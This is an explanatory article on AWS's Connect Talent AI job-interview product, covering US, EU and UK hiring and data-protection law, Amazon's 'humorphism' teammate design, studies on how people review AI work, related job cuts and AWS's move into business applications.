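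The order has not cancelled any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. Employers are still bound by the rules in New York, Illinois and California. The pressure has had its main effect in Colorado, where legislators dropped the duty to prevent discrimination but kept the duty to explain decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might delay the new version too.

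### A retailer in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles

Suppose a clothing retailer with $200 million in annual revenue uses Connect Talent in spring 2027 to fill 100 sales jobs in each of the three cities. In each city, 1,000 local residents apply. The retailer's recruiters read the 150 highest-scoring transcripts per city and reject everyone else based on their scores. The table lists the main duties and what AWS's records would contribute to meeting them, judging by what AWS has published.

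| Duty | New York | Chicago | Los Angeles | AWS's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants | Post a notice ten business days before the first interview | Give notice that AI is used in hiring | Give a detailed privacy notice before collecting data | A log of each interaction, possibly including the notice |
| Get consent | None specific to voice scoring | To recording, plus a written release for any voiceprint | To recording | The recording, if the applicant agrees aloud |
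| Audit for bias | Publish an independent audit less than a year old | Not required | Not required, but useful in court | Scores, but apparently not sex or race |
| Accommodate disability | Required | Required | Required | No accommodation feature described |
| Keep records | One year | One year | Four years | Transcripts, scores and reasons, for an unstated period |
| Respond after the interview | Describe the data and how long it is kept, on written request | No AI-specific duty | Explain how the software reached its output, on request; offer an opt-out or appeal unless an exception applies | The score, the quotations and the reasons |

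The retailer would find it simpler to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to run a separate process in each city. It would post one notice two weeks ahead, ask every applicant to agree to the recording and keep everything for four years. If the software made voiceprints, the Illinois act would require the retailer to delete those earlier.

The audit takes the most preparation. The retailer has to ask for applicants' sex and ethnicity on a voluntary form and give the auditor a way to match the answers with the scores. If it waits until the hiring season to arrange this, it can't lawfully start interviewing in New York on time.

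The logs would be most useful for explaining a particular score. They would be less useful for proving that a person made the decision, unless they also record what the recruiter read. Before signing, the retailer should ask whether they do, and whether they record the model version and any change to the threshold. Even complete logs couldn't show that the interview predicts who will sell clothes well.

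That gap matters most in Los Angeles. California's rules let an employer refuse an opt-out if the software only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose, and does not unlawfully discriminate. Without validity figures from AWS, the retailer would have trouble proving that the software works. It could instead let rejected applicants appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision, which the rules accept in place of an opt-out. If one in twenty of the 850 applicants rejected by score appealed, a recruiter would have about 43 transcripts to review, which would take less than six hours at eight minutes each.

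## European law on automated interviews

AWS first hosted Connect Talent in Virginia and Oregon, but the software supported languages that employers in Lyon, Hamburg or Milan could use with local applicants. If they do, European law applies, because it depends on where the software is used and where the applicants are, regardless of where the servers are. The interview language doesn't matter, so a Texas retailer that interviews local applicants in Spanish has no duties under European law.

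The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, including American companies. A US employer that uses a recruitment tool on candidates based in the EU may also fall directly under the act, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI*.

AWS does not appear to have added a European region for Connect Talent since the preview. It promised more regions "based on customer demand" in its preview FAQs, but the September notice lists none. MyBusinessFuture's *Amazon Connect launches four Agentic AI solutions in April 2026* (2026), written for German readers, says the product runs mainly in Frankfurt, which contradicts AWS's pages. A European employer should therefore expect its applicants' recordings to go to the United States. EU data protection law allows such transfers under certain conditions, for instance if the contract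 includes the EU's standard clauses.

### Why scoring an interview is high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Recruitment is one of them, and the act specifically mentions software that evaluates candidates. The European Commission warns that such software may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026. Its *Employment* includes an example that closely resembles Connect Talent. In the example, an AI system scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants, which determines who gets to the next stage. The Commission considers this high-risk.

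AWS leaves the final decision to the recruiter, but that would not change the classification. Another of the Commission's examples is a ranking tool that recruiters can override. It is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. The act exempts narrow procedural tasks, such as scheduling interviews or acknowledging applications. Connect Talent's automatic invitations might be exempt on their own, but its scoring would not be.

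The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. That version is unlikely to exempt AI interviewers, because the act itself names the evaluation of candidates.

### What AWS and the employer would have to do

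The act divides obligations between the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. AWS is the provider of Connect Talent, and the employer is the deployer.

AWS would have to manage the product's risks, check the data used to develop it for bias, document how it works, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee it. The act doesn't require an outside inspection of recruitment software, so AWS would then assess for itself whether the product meets the act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and register it in an EU database.

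The act's most useful requirement for buyers is that the software's instructions state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. AWS has published neither measure for Connect Talent. Because the act doesn't define accuracy for a job interview, AWS might report only how closely the system's scores match those of human raters, not how well they predict job performance.

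According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell applicants, affected employees and workers' representatives that it uses the system. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the main reasons for it.

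Employers are also responsible for the relevance of any input data they control. For Connect Talent, this arguably includes the job description. A warehouse that pastes in an old description requiring "excellent communication skills" could therefore be breaking the law if the job doesn't need them.

AWS lets employers put their own brand on the candidate portal, which could make them providers under the act, because a company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system can become its provider. A logo on a web page may not be enough to trigger this rule, and the act lets the two companies allocate the duties differently by contract. An employer should still make sure the contract leaves the provider's duties with AWS, particularly since the preview terms put so much legal responsibility on customers.

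Member states can add protections for workers. In Germany, the works council that employees elect to represent them has to approve an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, even if the employer used AI to write them. An AI-generated rubric and a pass mark would probably count as such guidelines.

### The postponed deadline

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The law postponed the duties for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. Its text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the act were late. A retailer hiring for Christmas 2027 will probably finish most of its interviews before the duties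 apply.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| AI systems must tell people they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated speech so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk duties for recruitment systems | 2 December 2027 |
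| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Colleen Aubrey has said that applicants will know about the AI, and the rule in the second row makes this a legal duty in the EU. If Connect Talent uses Nova Sonic, the watermark Amazon puts on that model's speech could help AWS comply with the rule in the third row.

The high-risk duties may not apply to Connect Talent even in December 2027. The act exempts systems that were lawfully on the EU market before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of the same "type and model" reached the EU market. If AWS supplies the software to one European employer before then, it could keep selling the same version to others without meeting those duties.

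That exemption may not last long for a cloud service, because AWS updates its software often. Adding a language might not count as a significant design change, but replacing the model that scores the answers probably would. Employers should ask AWS whether it intends to rely on the exemption. A supplier that relies on it could lawfully sell an automated interviewer in 2028 without the accuracy figures that buyers of newer products would get.

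The amending law also makes it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, so an employer may not have the data it needs to compare groups. Providers and deployers can now use sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They can't pass it on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. AWS could avoid much of the difficulty of using sensitive data by testing with scripted recordings first.

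### Reading emotions from a voice

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers job applicants as well as employees. It applies both to employers that use such systems and to the companies that sell them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Breaking the ban can cost a large company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

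The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Commission counts tone of voice, facial expressions and the way a person types as biometric data. The Commission does not count written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

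Suppose an applicant to the furniture shop says "I'd really love to work here." The ban covers software that infers her enthusiasm from the pitch of her voice, but not a language model that infers it from the transcript, because the model uses only her words. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) gives a similar example, an interview tool that judges enthusiasm, confidence or stress from candidates' voices and faces. It cites the weak science behind emotion recognition as one reason for the ban, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

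Scoring tone of voice would therefore break the law if the score depended on how confident or nervous the applicant seemed. Measuring how fast someone talks or detecting a whisper is not an emotional inference unless the software treats the result as a sign of an emotion, such as nervousness. A rubric that rewards "enthusiasm" is safest if the scoring model receives only a transcript. AWS has not said whether Connect Talent scores applicants from transcripts alone.

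*Amazon Connect expands agentic speech-to-speech voice experiences to the London (Europe) region* (AWS, 2026) advertises that the voice agents in AWS's contact-centre product adapt their responses to a customer's tone and sentiment. That is lawful with customers because the workplace ban doesn't protect them. An AI interviewer that detected anxiety in an applicant's voice and softened its own voice in response might break the ban, even if the anxiety never affected the score and the applicant welcomed the change.

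AWS has not announced this feature for Connect Talent. If the product uses a speech-to-speech model, the legal question would be whether the model has "inferred" an emotion when it responds to an applicant's tone without labelling it as one. No court appears to have decided this. A European employer could avoid the risk by asking AWS to switch off any adaptation to tone, or to use a chain of separate models in which the language model receives only text.

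### When a score is a decision

Employers already face limits on automated rejection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The 2026 changes to the AI Act did not alter the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

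On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice largely rejected an argument vendors used to make, that their software only produces a score and the customer makes the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but kept the weightings secret and argued that lenders made the decisions.

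The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law would have left a gap, because the credit bureau would have had no duty to explain its score, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

The ruling creates a problem for the recruiter who reads only the 150 highest-scoring transcripts out of 1,000, because rejecting the other 850 applicants without reading their transcripts goes further than drawing strongly on the score. Although a person chose the threshold, the software applied it to each applicant, so nobody considered any of the 850 individually.

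The recruiter turns down 50 applicants after reading their transcripts. A person has made that decision if the recruiter weighs the applicants' answers and sometimes disagrees with the scores. But if the recruiter just takes the top 100 by score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the decision was automated for these 50 too.

Unlike SCHUFA, which calculates scores on its own account and sells them to many lenders, AWS probably processes applicants' data on each employer's instructions. If so, the employer would be responsible for both the score and the rejection, and could not send an applicant to AWS for an explanation.

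Two of the three exceptions in Article 22 are authorisation by national or EU law, which is unlikely to help a furniture shop, and explicit consent. Applicants must give consent freely, and someone who needs the job has little freedom to refuse. An employer relying on consent would therefore have to offer a real alternative, such as an interview with a person.

The third exception covers decisions necessary for entering into a contract. European data protection regulators have accepted that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer gets tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much weaker for 1,000 applications, because four recruiters could read every transcript in about a week.

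Even under the consent and contract exceptions, rejected applicants can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. They can also ask how the software reached the result. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this explanation has to be understandable and that a formula alone is not enough. Connect Talent's rubric and quotations would be a good start toward such an explanation. The employer still needs one of the exceptions for an automated rejection to be lawful, even if it offers human review.

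American law mostly requires notices and records, and otherwise leaves applicants to sue over discriminatory results. European law also restricts automated decisions, even unbiased ones. From December 2027, it will also require vendors to show that a new product meets set standards before they sell it. An employer that rejected the 850 applicants by score could comply with New York's rules by publishing an audit and giving notice, but in Paris it would need a legal ground for letting the software reject them.

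### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020 but kept its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with a looser rule, which took effect in February 2026. Employers can now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

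A British retailer could therefore automatically reject the 850 applicants based on their scores and have a recruiter review the transcripts of those who object. To treat the decisions as human, it would need "meaningful human involvement" in each one. A recruiter who just clicked "reject" beside a list of low scores would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

The old restrictions largely remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data. This could surprise employers, because a transcript contains such data when an applicant mentions her mosque or an illness, even unprompted. Removing those details before scoring would reduce the risk.

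The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations in a November 2024 report. Some tools inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names, a method too inaccurate for monitoring bias. The regulator told employers to assess the privacy risks before buying a tool and to set out each party's responsibilities in the contract. That advice predates the new rule, so employers also need to check the regulator's newer guidance on automated decisions before using scores to reject applicants automatically.

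## Humorphism: designing AI as a teammate

The way software presents its work affects how carefully a recruiter reviews an AI's scores. AWS calls its approach to that presentation "humorphism", which Amazon defines in the launch announcement as the principle that "AI should work like a teammate, not a tool". Amazon says it designed the Connect products around this principle from the ground up. Colleen Aubrey put the aim to Bensinger as a question: "How do we translate the human behaviors of working together into a product?"

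### From the desktop to the colleague

The name "humorphism" echoes skeuomorphism, the practice of making software look like the physical thing it replaces. Early computer interfaces imitated an office desk, with folders and a wastebasket, so that people could guess what each icon did. This approach suits a program that does nothing until someone clicks on it.

Amazon argues that an interface modelled on objects such as folders doesn't suit AI agents, which can "reason, remember, and act independently". A folder shows where a document is, but it can't show what an agent did overnight, why, or what it is unsure about. AWS therefore wants an interface modelled on how colleagues work together. A good colleague speaks up when you are stuck, waits when you are concentrating and remembers what they learned last time.

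Agents do need a way to report what they did while nobody was watching, but a colleague is only one possible model for this. A bank statement also reports what happened in your absence, without imitating a person.

The idea comes from Hector Ouilhet Olmos, AWS's vice president of design for applied AI, who previously led design for Google Assistant, according to The Org's *Hector Ouilhet*. He says he has been developing it since 2024. The Creative Factor interviewed him for *Hector Ouilhet Olmos* in 2026, as he began his second year at Amazon, so he may have had the idea before he joined.

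In *The Humorphic Partnership*, an essay on his own AI agent, Ouilhet Olmos (2026) calls on designers to "dismantle the user interface and build the human interface". He objects to the word "user" because it reduces a person to a role in one session. He argues that software companies have spent two decades treating people as streams of clicks. He would rather copy how people negotiate, interrupt, escalate a problem or share a silence.

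### What changes in the software

Ouilhet Olmos told The Creative Factor that people struggled with humorphism at first because it "sounds so simple". His team responded by releasing ten "foundations" with sources of inspiration and example interfaces. Humorphism changes a product most where it determines what the agent can see, when it speaks and what it remembers.

Many companies add AI to existing software as a chat panel, which often doesn't reflect what is on the main screen. Ouilhet Olmos wants the agent to see what the person sees and follow the cursor, so that "this" means whatever the cursor is next to. A recruiter at the furniture shop could then point at a score and ask "Why is this a 3?" without naming the applicant and the question. AWS has not said whether the agent behind Connect Talent's chat window can follow the cursor.

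In another pattern, "Walk Me Through It", the agent takes over the screen and explains something step by step. In Connect Talent, it could open a transcript and show the passage behind each score. That would save the recruiter time, but the agent would also choose what the recruiter reads.

When an AI teammate offers help matters as much as what it says. *Humorphism* (2026), an event page from the design company IDEO, describes a May session where Ouilhet Olmos showed prototypes that watched what people did and offered help. IDEO warns that a badly made version would interrupt with certainty when tact was needed.

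Applicants finish interviews at all hours, but Connect Talent waits and gives the recruiter one brief in the morning instead of sending a message after each call. A good colleague would still interrupt for some things, such as an applicant who asks for captions at 9 p.m. or a fault that cuts off every call. AWS has not said whether Connect Talent would contact the recruiter before morning in such cases.

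The most ambitious change is that the agent learns from corrections. In Connect Decisions, the supply-chain product, the agent might recommend the cheaper response to a disruption when the planner wants the faster one. The agent then says "Help me understand your reasoning", saves the planner's answer as a skill and asks fewer questions next time.

In hiring, this feature could undermine the structured interview. Suppose a recruiter lowers an applicant's score on the lamp question from 5 to 3 and explains that the applicant nearly promised an exception. If the agent then applies that reason, it will judge the next 600 applicants more strictly than the first 400. A recruiter who dislikes hesitant speakers could also write "lacked confidence" a few times and teach the agent to mark down everyone who hesitates. An agent like this could pick up a bias from a week of corrections, whereas Amazon's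 abandoned résumé tool learned its bias from ten years of applications.

Amazon says its Connect products all learn a customer's business and get "smarter over time". AWS has not specified whether that includes how Connect Talent scores answers. The safest design would turn each correction into a proposed change to the rubric, require a second person to approve it, and then rescore every applicant under the new version.

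### A four-month study of one person

*Co-Ontogeny by Archetypal Scaffolding* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) is the most detailed account of humorphism in use. It describes Alicia, a personal AI agent that Ouilhet Olmos built on Anthropic's Claude models and studied from January to May 2026, working independently of Amazon.

Alicia and Ouilhet Olmos read and write the same collection of text files. Every week the software writes a profile of itself, a profile of him and a third document, the "delta", about how well they are working together. He can read everything it stores. The paper calls this a "humorphic partnership" and sets six conditions for one:

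- Both partners keep lasting descriptions of themselves.
- They share a memory that both can read and write.
- Each keeps a description of the other.
- These descriptions develop over time.
- A separate record describes the partnership itself.
- The software can revise the descriptions without being told to.

The study covers 123 days, but the log behind its main statistic covers only the last month. Two of Alicia's six modes accounted for 85% of the 181 logged interactions. In those modes, the agent narrates its owner's personal growth or brings back old notes. Ouilhet Olmos concludes that the partnership is mainly about witnessing his growth, not helping with tasks.

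His clearest example of mutual influence begins with a voice note about a new "dynamic grammar". Ten hours later, Alicia described the grammar as one that "belongs to both of us". Two days after that, he spoke of the grammar "we're seeking". The timestamps establish the order of events, but people say "we" for many reasons, and he chose this example from his own records.

The paper also praises Alicia for reporting its own decline. The agent rated its self-improvement routine 50% effective in one week, 36.4% in the next and 0% in each of the following three. However, all 41 checks on the routine returned "insufficient data", so the zeros may mean there was nothing to measure. If so, Alicia was still right to admit that instead of inventing progress.

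A study of one person can prove that something is possible, reveal faults and suggest what to test next, and this one does all three. Alicia cut off replies in the middle of emotional moments, and one of its updates erased the record it needed to judge that update. Its modes for warning its owner and for dealing with difficult feelings fell out of use. But the study can't establish that Alicia made its owner more "present", as he reports, or that it would do so for anyone else. He developed Alicia and is both the study's subject and its author, so his expectations could have affected every stage.

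Ouilhet Olmos acknowledges these limits and names results that would count against his claims. For instance, the idea of a partnership-level record would fail if an outsider could work out everything in the delta from the two separate profiles. He has registered a larger study in advance and promises to publish the results, whatever they are.

The results provide little evidence about Connect Talent, because Alicia has no task to finish and no third person's job depends on what it writes. The paper doesn't count ChatGPT with memory as a humorphic partnership because ChatGPT keeps no record of the partnership itself, and AWS has not described such a record for Connect Talent either. The "teammate" in AWS's marketing is therefore a much looser idea than a humorphic partnership.

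One of Alicia's failures could well recur in hiring. Ouilhet Olmos admits in his essay that he began writing in Alicia's vocabulary, which the agent quoted back to him as evidence that it had understood him. "It does not feel like dependence," he writes. "It feels like clarity." A recruiter could similarly gradually adopt an agent's criteria for a good answer and approve more of its scores. If the agent learned from those approvals, it would treat them as confirmation of its scoring.

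### Whether people check a teammate's work

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that human-like interfaces stress the similarities between AI and people and hide the differences. Chat software takes turns and pauses to "think" like a person, while the warning that it makes mistakes appears in small print. People then rely on it too much, especially when its answers are hard to check. The paper favors interfaces that reveal the underlying system, for example by showing how much energy an answer used or what the software has inferred about the person. It makes a design argument and does not include an experiment.

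Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, and researchers from Boston Consulting Group ran an experiment with HR and finance managers, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. SUCCESS reports that 1,261 managers got five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The researchers told them at random that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee, but only the label differed.

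Among managers whose companies already put AI agents on the organisation chart, those reviewing the AI employee's work caught 16% fewer errors than those reviewing the AI tool's work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop. It also reports that managers' individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, while the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8.

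MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, reports that managers checked work most carefully when they thought a person had done it. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that managers treat AI employees as producers of work but do not monitor them "like human subordinates".

Wiles thinks the label changed whom the managers held responsible for mistakes, not that it made them trust the AI more. She says in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* that if you call your spreadsheet Steve, you may come to believe "that Steve made a mistake". The managers reviewing the AI employee's work were also 44% more likely to ask for another review. That may be sensible in a large finance department, but a lone recruiter with 1,000 interviews has nobody else to review them.

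The label had little effect at companies without AI on the organisation chart. AWS calling the product a "teammate" on a product page may therefore do less harm than an employer giving Connect Talent a name and a job title. The estimate is rough because only 23% of the managers, about 290 people, worked at companies with AI on the chart, and the experiment split them between three labels.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people hold a human worker more responsible when the worker's teammate is an AI than when it is another person. In a scenario about serious misconduct in bank lending, the difference was 14 points on a 100-point scale. This result and Wiles's can both be true, because these experiments compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles compared an AI employee with an AI tool. A recruiter may feel more responsible working with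 an AI teammate than with a human one, but less responsible than when using an AI tool.

Human-like design does not always increase trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries talked to different versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a first name, an informal style, a varying reply speed and a warm manner. People rated it about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but no more competent or intelligent. It did not increase trust overall, and its effect on trust varied by country.

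These chats were short and participants had little at stake, so the findings can't rule out misplaced trust in hiring. Together with Wiles's results, though, they suggest that critics should worry less about recruiters liking the agent and more about recruiters no longer feeling that the decision is theirs.

### The reply from AWS

Ouilhet Olmos agrees that trust is a problem. In *Why Headless Needs Humorphism, According to AWS*, he told Roche (2026) that people trust ordinary software because they can watch it work, but agents do most of their work out of sight, so "trust has to be built." He also said people are "more than the thing that clicks a button", and he rejects the usual meaning of "human in the loop", in which a person presses "accept" when something is too risky for the machine.

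Those are good aims, but a recruiter has little chance to learn whether Connect Talent deserves trust. After 30 mornings of tidy briefs, the recruiter will feel confident in the agent without having seen how any rejected applicant would have done in the job. In Amazon AGI Lab's *Designing AI interfaces that align with how people actually work*, Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at Amazon, says that you trust a model if it does what you predict. By that standard, a recruiter could trust an agent that always marks down hesitant applicants, even if some of them would have done the job well.

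AWS could design the brief to make the recruiter think. The brief could hide a score until the recruiter has read the answer, flag passages with poor audio and put the most doubtful scores first. Similarly, So and colleagues recommend that interfaces signal uncertainty and call for the user's judgment, even if that slows people down. A conscientious teammate would also admit to being unsure, so the critics and AWS should be able to agree on this point.

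The teammate metaphor may also suit some tasks better than others. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers, found that treating AI as a teammate worked well for brainstorming and early drafts but caused hesitation when someone had to answer for the result. One participant said that with a collaborator "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Microsoft's design guidance similarly accepts more personality in creative or coaching roles and recommends a neutral manner for transactional and technical tasks. By that standard, Connect Talent could act like a teammate when it drafts interview questions with the recruiter and like a plain tool when it reports scores.

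### A teammate for the recruiter, an assessor for the applicant

AWS's description of a teammate fits how Connect Talent works with the recruiter, but not how it works with the applicant. The recruiter can question the agent's reasons and overrule it, while the applicant answers its questions and waits for a result.

Ouilhet Olmos values Alicia because he can read and correct everything it records about him, and he advises other developers to offer the same. Connect Talent, by contrast, gives its notes to the recruiter, and AWS has not described any way for applicants to see them. Letting applicants read the transcript and correct errors before scoring would be a modest step towards treating them as partners too.

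A more human voice matters much more to applicants than to the recruiter, who mostly reads. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. An interviewer that replies promptly and doesn't cut people off is easier to talk to, so AWS would have good reason to work on those qualities even if it didn't want to imitate a person.

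The same changes will make the agent seem more like a person, and telling applicants that it is an AI won't fully prevent this. Everyone in the study knew they were talking to a chatbot, but 68% still found it at least somewhat human-like. An applicant might mention an illness as they would to a sympathetic listener, or take a friendly tone as a sign that the interview is going well, even though the agent's tone is no indication of their score.

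An AI can conduct a good interview without a convincing voice. In the Philippine experiment, applicants found the AI interviewer less natural than human recruiters but felt about as comfortable with it, and more of them got offers.

Some human habits would help applicants more than a pleasant voice. Ouilhet Olmos told The Creative Factor about an agent at UC San Diego Health that asks nervous patients to repeat their appointment date, which catches misunderstandings before the call ends. An interviewer could similarly read back a key point, such as "You didn't promise a refund, is that right?", so that the applicant could correct a mistake before it affected the score. Doing this with everyone would be fairer than doing it only with people who sound nervous, and in the EU it would avoid the ban on inferring emotions from a voice.

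### Teammates and job cuts

In December 2025, Colleen Aubrey told an AWS conference that AI teammates could become "as essential as the people sitting right next to you", GeekWire reported. Amazon was cutting about 14,000 corporate jobs at the time, according to HR Grapevine (2025). A spokesperson said the cuts were unrelated to AI adoption and pointed to comments by Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of HR, about streamlining the company and redirecting investment.

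Amazon cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and April 2026. Bensinger reported that the company had tied some of the cuts to efficiencies from AI, but Amazon does not appear to have published how many. The two accounts may refer to different rounds of cuts. The distinction between cuts caused by AI and other cuts is also blurry, because a company can cut a job to help pay for AI even if no AI does that job. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* reports that Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has written that AI will "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the coming years.

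Platformer's Casey Newton asked AWS chief executive Matt Garman whether Connect Talent came close to automating a whole job. Garman replied that it was "automating away jobs and replacing them with new things to do." He said recruiters would rather look for talented people and guide candidates through the process than enter details and send out interview times. Those last two tasks are clerical, but Connect Talent also interviews and scores applicants, which takes more skill.

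Garman also argued that new technology creates work. He pointed out that Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and graduates in 2026 and said employers were hiring more software developers than ever. When Newton asked how many occupations have related work for people to move into, Garman said he didn't know. What happens to developers may not predict what happens to recruiters. Companies may order more software when it gets cheaper, but a shop that needs 300 temporary staff won't hire 600 just because interviews cost less.

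Amazon also offers training. *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026) describes a $2.5 billion investment meant to prepare at least 50 million people for changes in their jobs. That is at most $50 per person, which is too little to retrain most recruiters.

The number of recruiters an employer still needs will depend on how seriously it takes Amazon's promise that "the recruiter makes the call". Reading every transcript would take about half as long as interviewing everyone by phone, so much of the work would remain. Reading only the highest-scoring transcripts would leave far less work.

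## AWS's move into business applications

AWS earns most of its revenue by renting out computing services such as servers, storage and databases. Customers pay for what they use, and their own engineers build the software that runs on it. Business applications such as Connect Talent are finished software, each designed for one kind of work. Their buyers are managers in fields such as recruitment or supply chains, who may never have dealt with AWS and want to fill jobs or keep shelves stocked without employing programmers.

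The furniture shop could build its own AI interviewer by renting a speech model and a language model through AWS's Bedrock platform and paying engineers to build the interview, the scoring and the recruiter's dashboard around them. The shop would control everything, including which model scores the answers, but would have to maintain it all. With Connect Talent, AWS makes those choices and does the maintenance. When GeekWire asked Colleen Aubrey why companies wouldn't build such software themselves, she said that transforming a whole business function, rather than one task, calls for a purpose-built product.

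### What AWS announced in April

At the event on 28 April 2026, AWS expanded its offerings for both kinds of customer. Connect, a call-centre product since 2017, became a family of four applications. AWS renamed the original product Connect Customer and added Talent and a supply-chain application, Decisions. The fourth, Connect Health, had come out a month earlier and handles patient verification, appointments and clinical notes. Decisions went on general sale in Northern Virginia and Ireland on the day of the event, with a free trial (AWS, 2026), while Talent was still in preview.

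AWS added a desktop app to Quick, its AI assistant for office work. The app can use the files and calendar on a person's computer. People can sign up with a personal email address and don't need an AWS account (AWS, 2026). AWS can therefore reach office workers without first persuading their IT department.

For customers who build their own software, AWS brought OpenAI's models to Bedrock in a limited preview, which a revised agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made possible. The models filled a gap in AWS's offerings, but customers can also get them from Microsoft, so they are not much of a reason to choose AWS.

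### Why AWS wants to sell applications

Revenue alone hardly explains AWS's move into business applications. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 37% from a year earlier, and kept 39.4% of it as operating profit, according to Fortune (2026). Its quarterly revenue rose by more than $4.6 billion from the previous quarter, over four times the annual rate of $1 billion that Connect reached in 2025, eight years after its launch.

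Another advantage of applications for AWS is that customers find them harder to leave than language models. A company can often switch models with modest changes to its software. But after a hiring season, Connect Talent holds an employer's interview templates, thresholds and past scores, which a competitor would have to recreate.

Applications also use the computing services that AWS already sells. 李 describes four layers beneath the Connect products: chips, the models on Bedrock, data storage, and tools for building agents. Each interview or forecast adds some demand for those layers, including from companies that would never have rented them directly.

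The disadvantage is that AWS now competes with some of its own customers. Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2025 listed new AWS agreements with the job site Indeed and with Salesforce, which sells customer-service software that competes with Connect Customer. Aubrey told GeekWire that this was "a newer dynamic" for the cloud business but familiar to Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants. Software companies deciding where to keep their data may not find that comparison reassuring.

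### How Connect Decisions forecasts demand

A supply planner decides how much of each product to order, when to order it and where to keep it. Connect Decisions divides this work among six AI agents, which 李 lists as onboarding, demand planning, supply planning, root cause, recommendation and actions.

The onboarding agent connects data from the company's existing systems and flags errors before they affect a forecast. According to AWS's documentation, planners can enter business rules in plain language and preview the result before committing to it.

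The software then forecasts demand for each product. No single method suits every product. An average of recent sales works well for milk but badly for snow shovels, and a product launched last week has almost no sales to average. Connect Decisions therefore combines several forecasting models into an ensemble, and chooses and tunes the mix for each product.

One of these models is Chronos-2, a foundation model for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as weekly sales. Such a model learns general patterns from many series, so it can forecast a series it wasn't trained on. Another model comes from Amazon's Supply Chain Optimization Technologies (SCOT). Abhishek Gupta, a director at SCOT, told Supply Chain Dive that its systems determine what Amazon buys, where to put it and how to ship it to customers.

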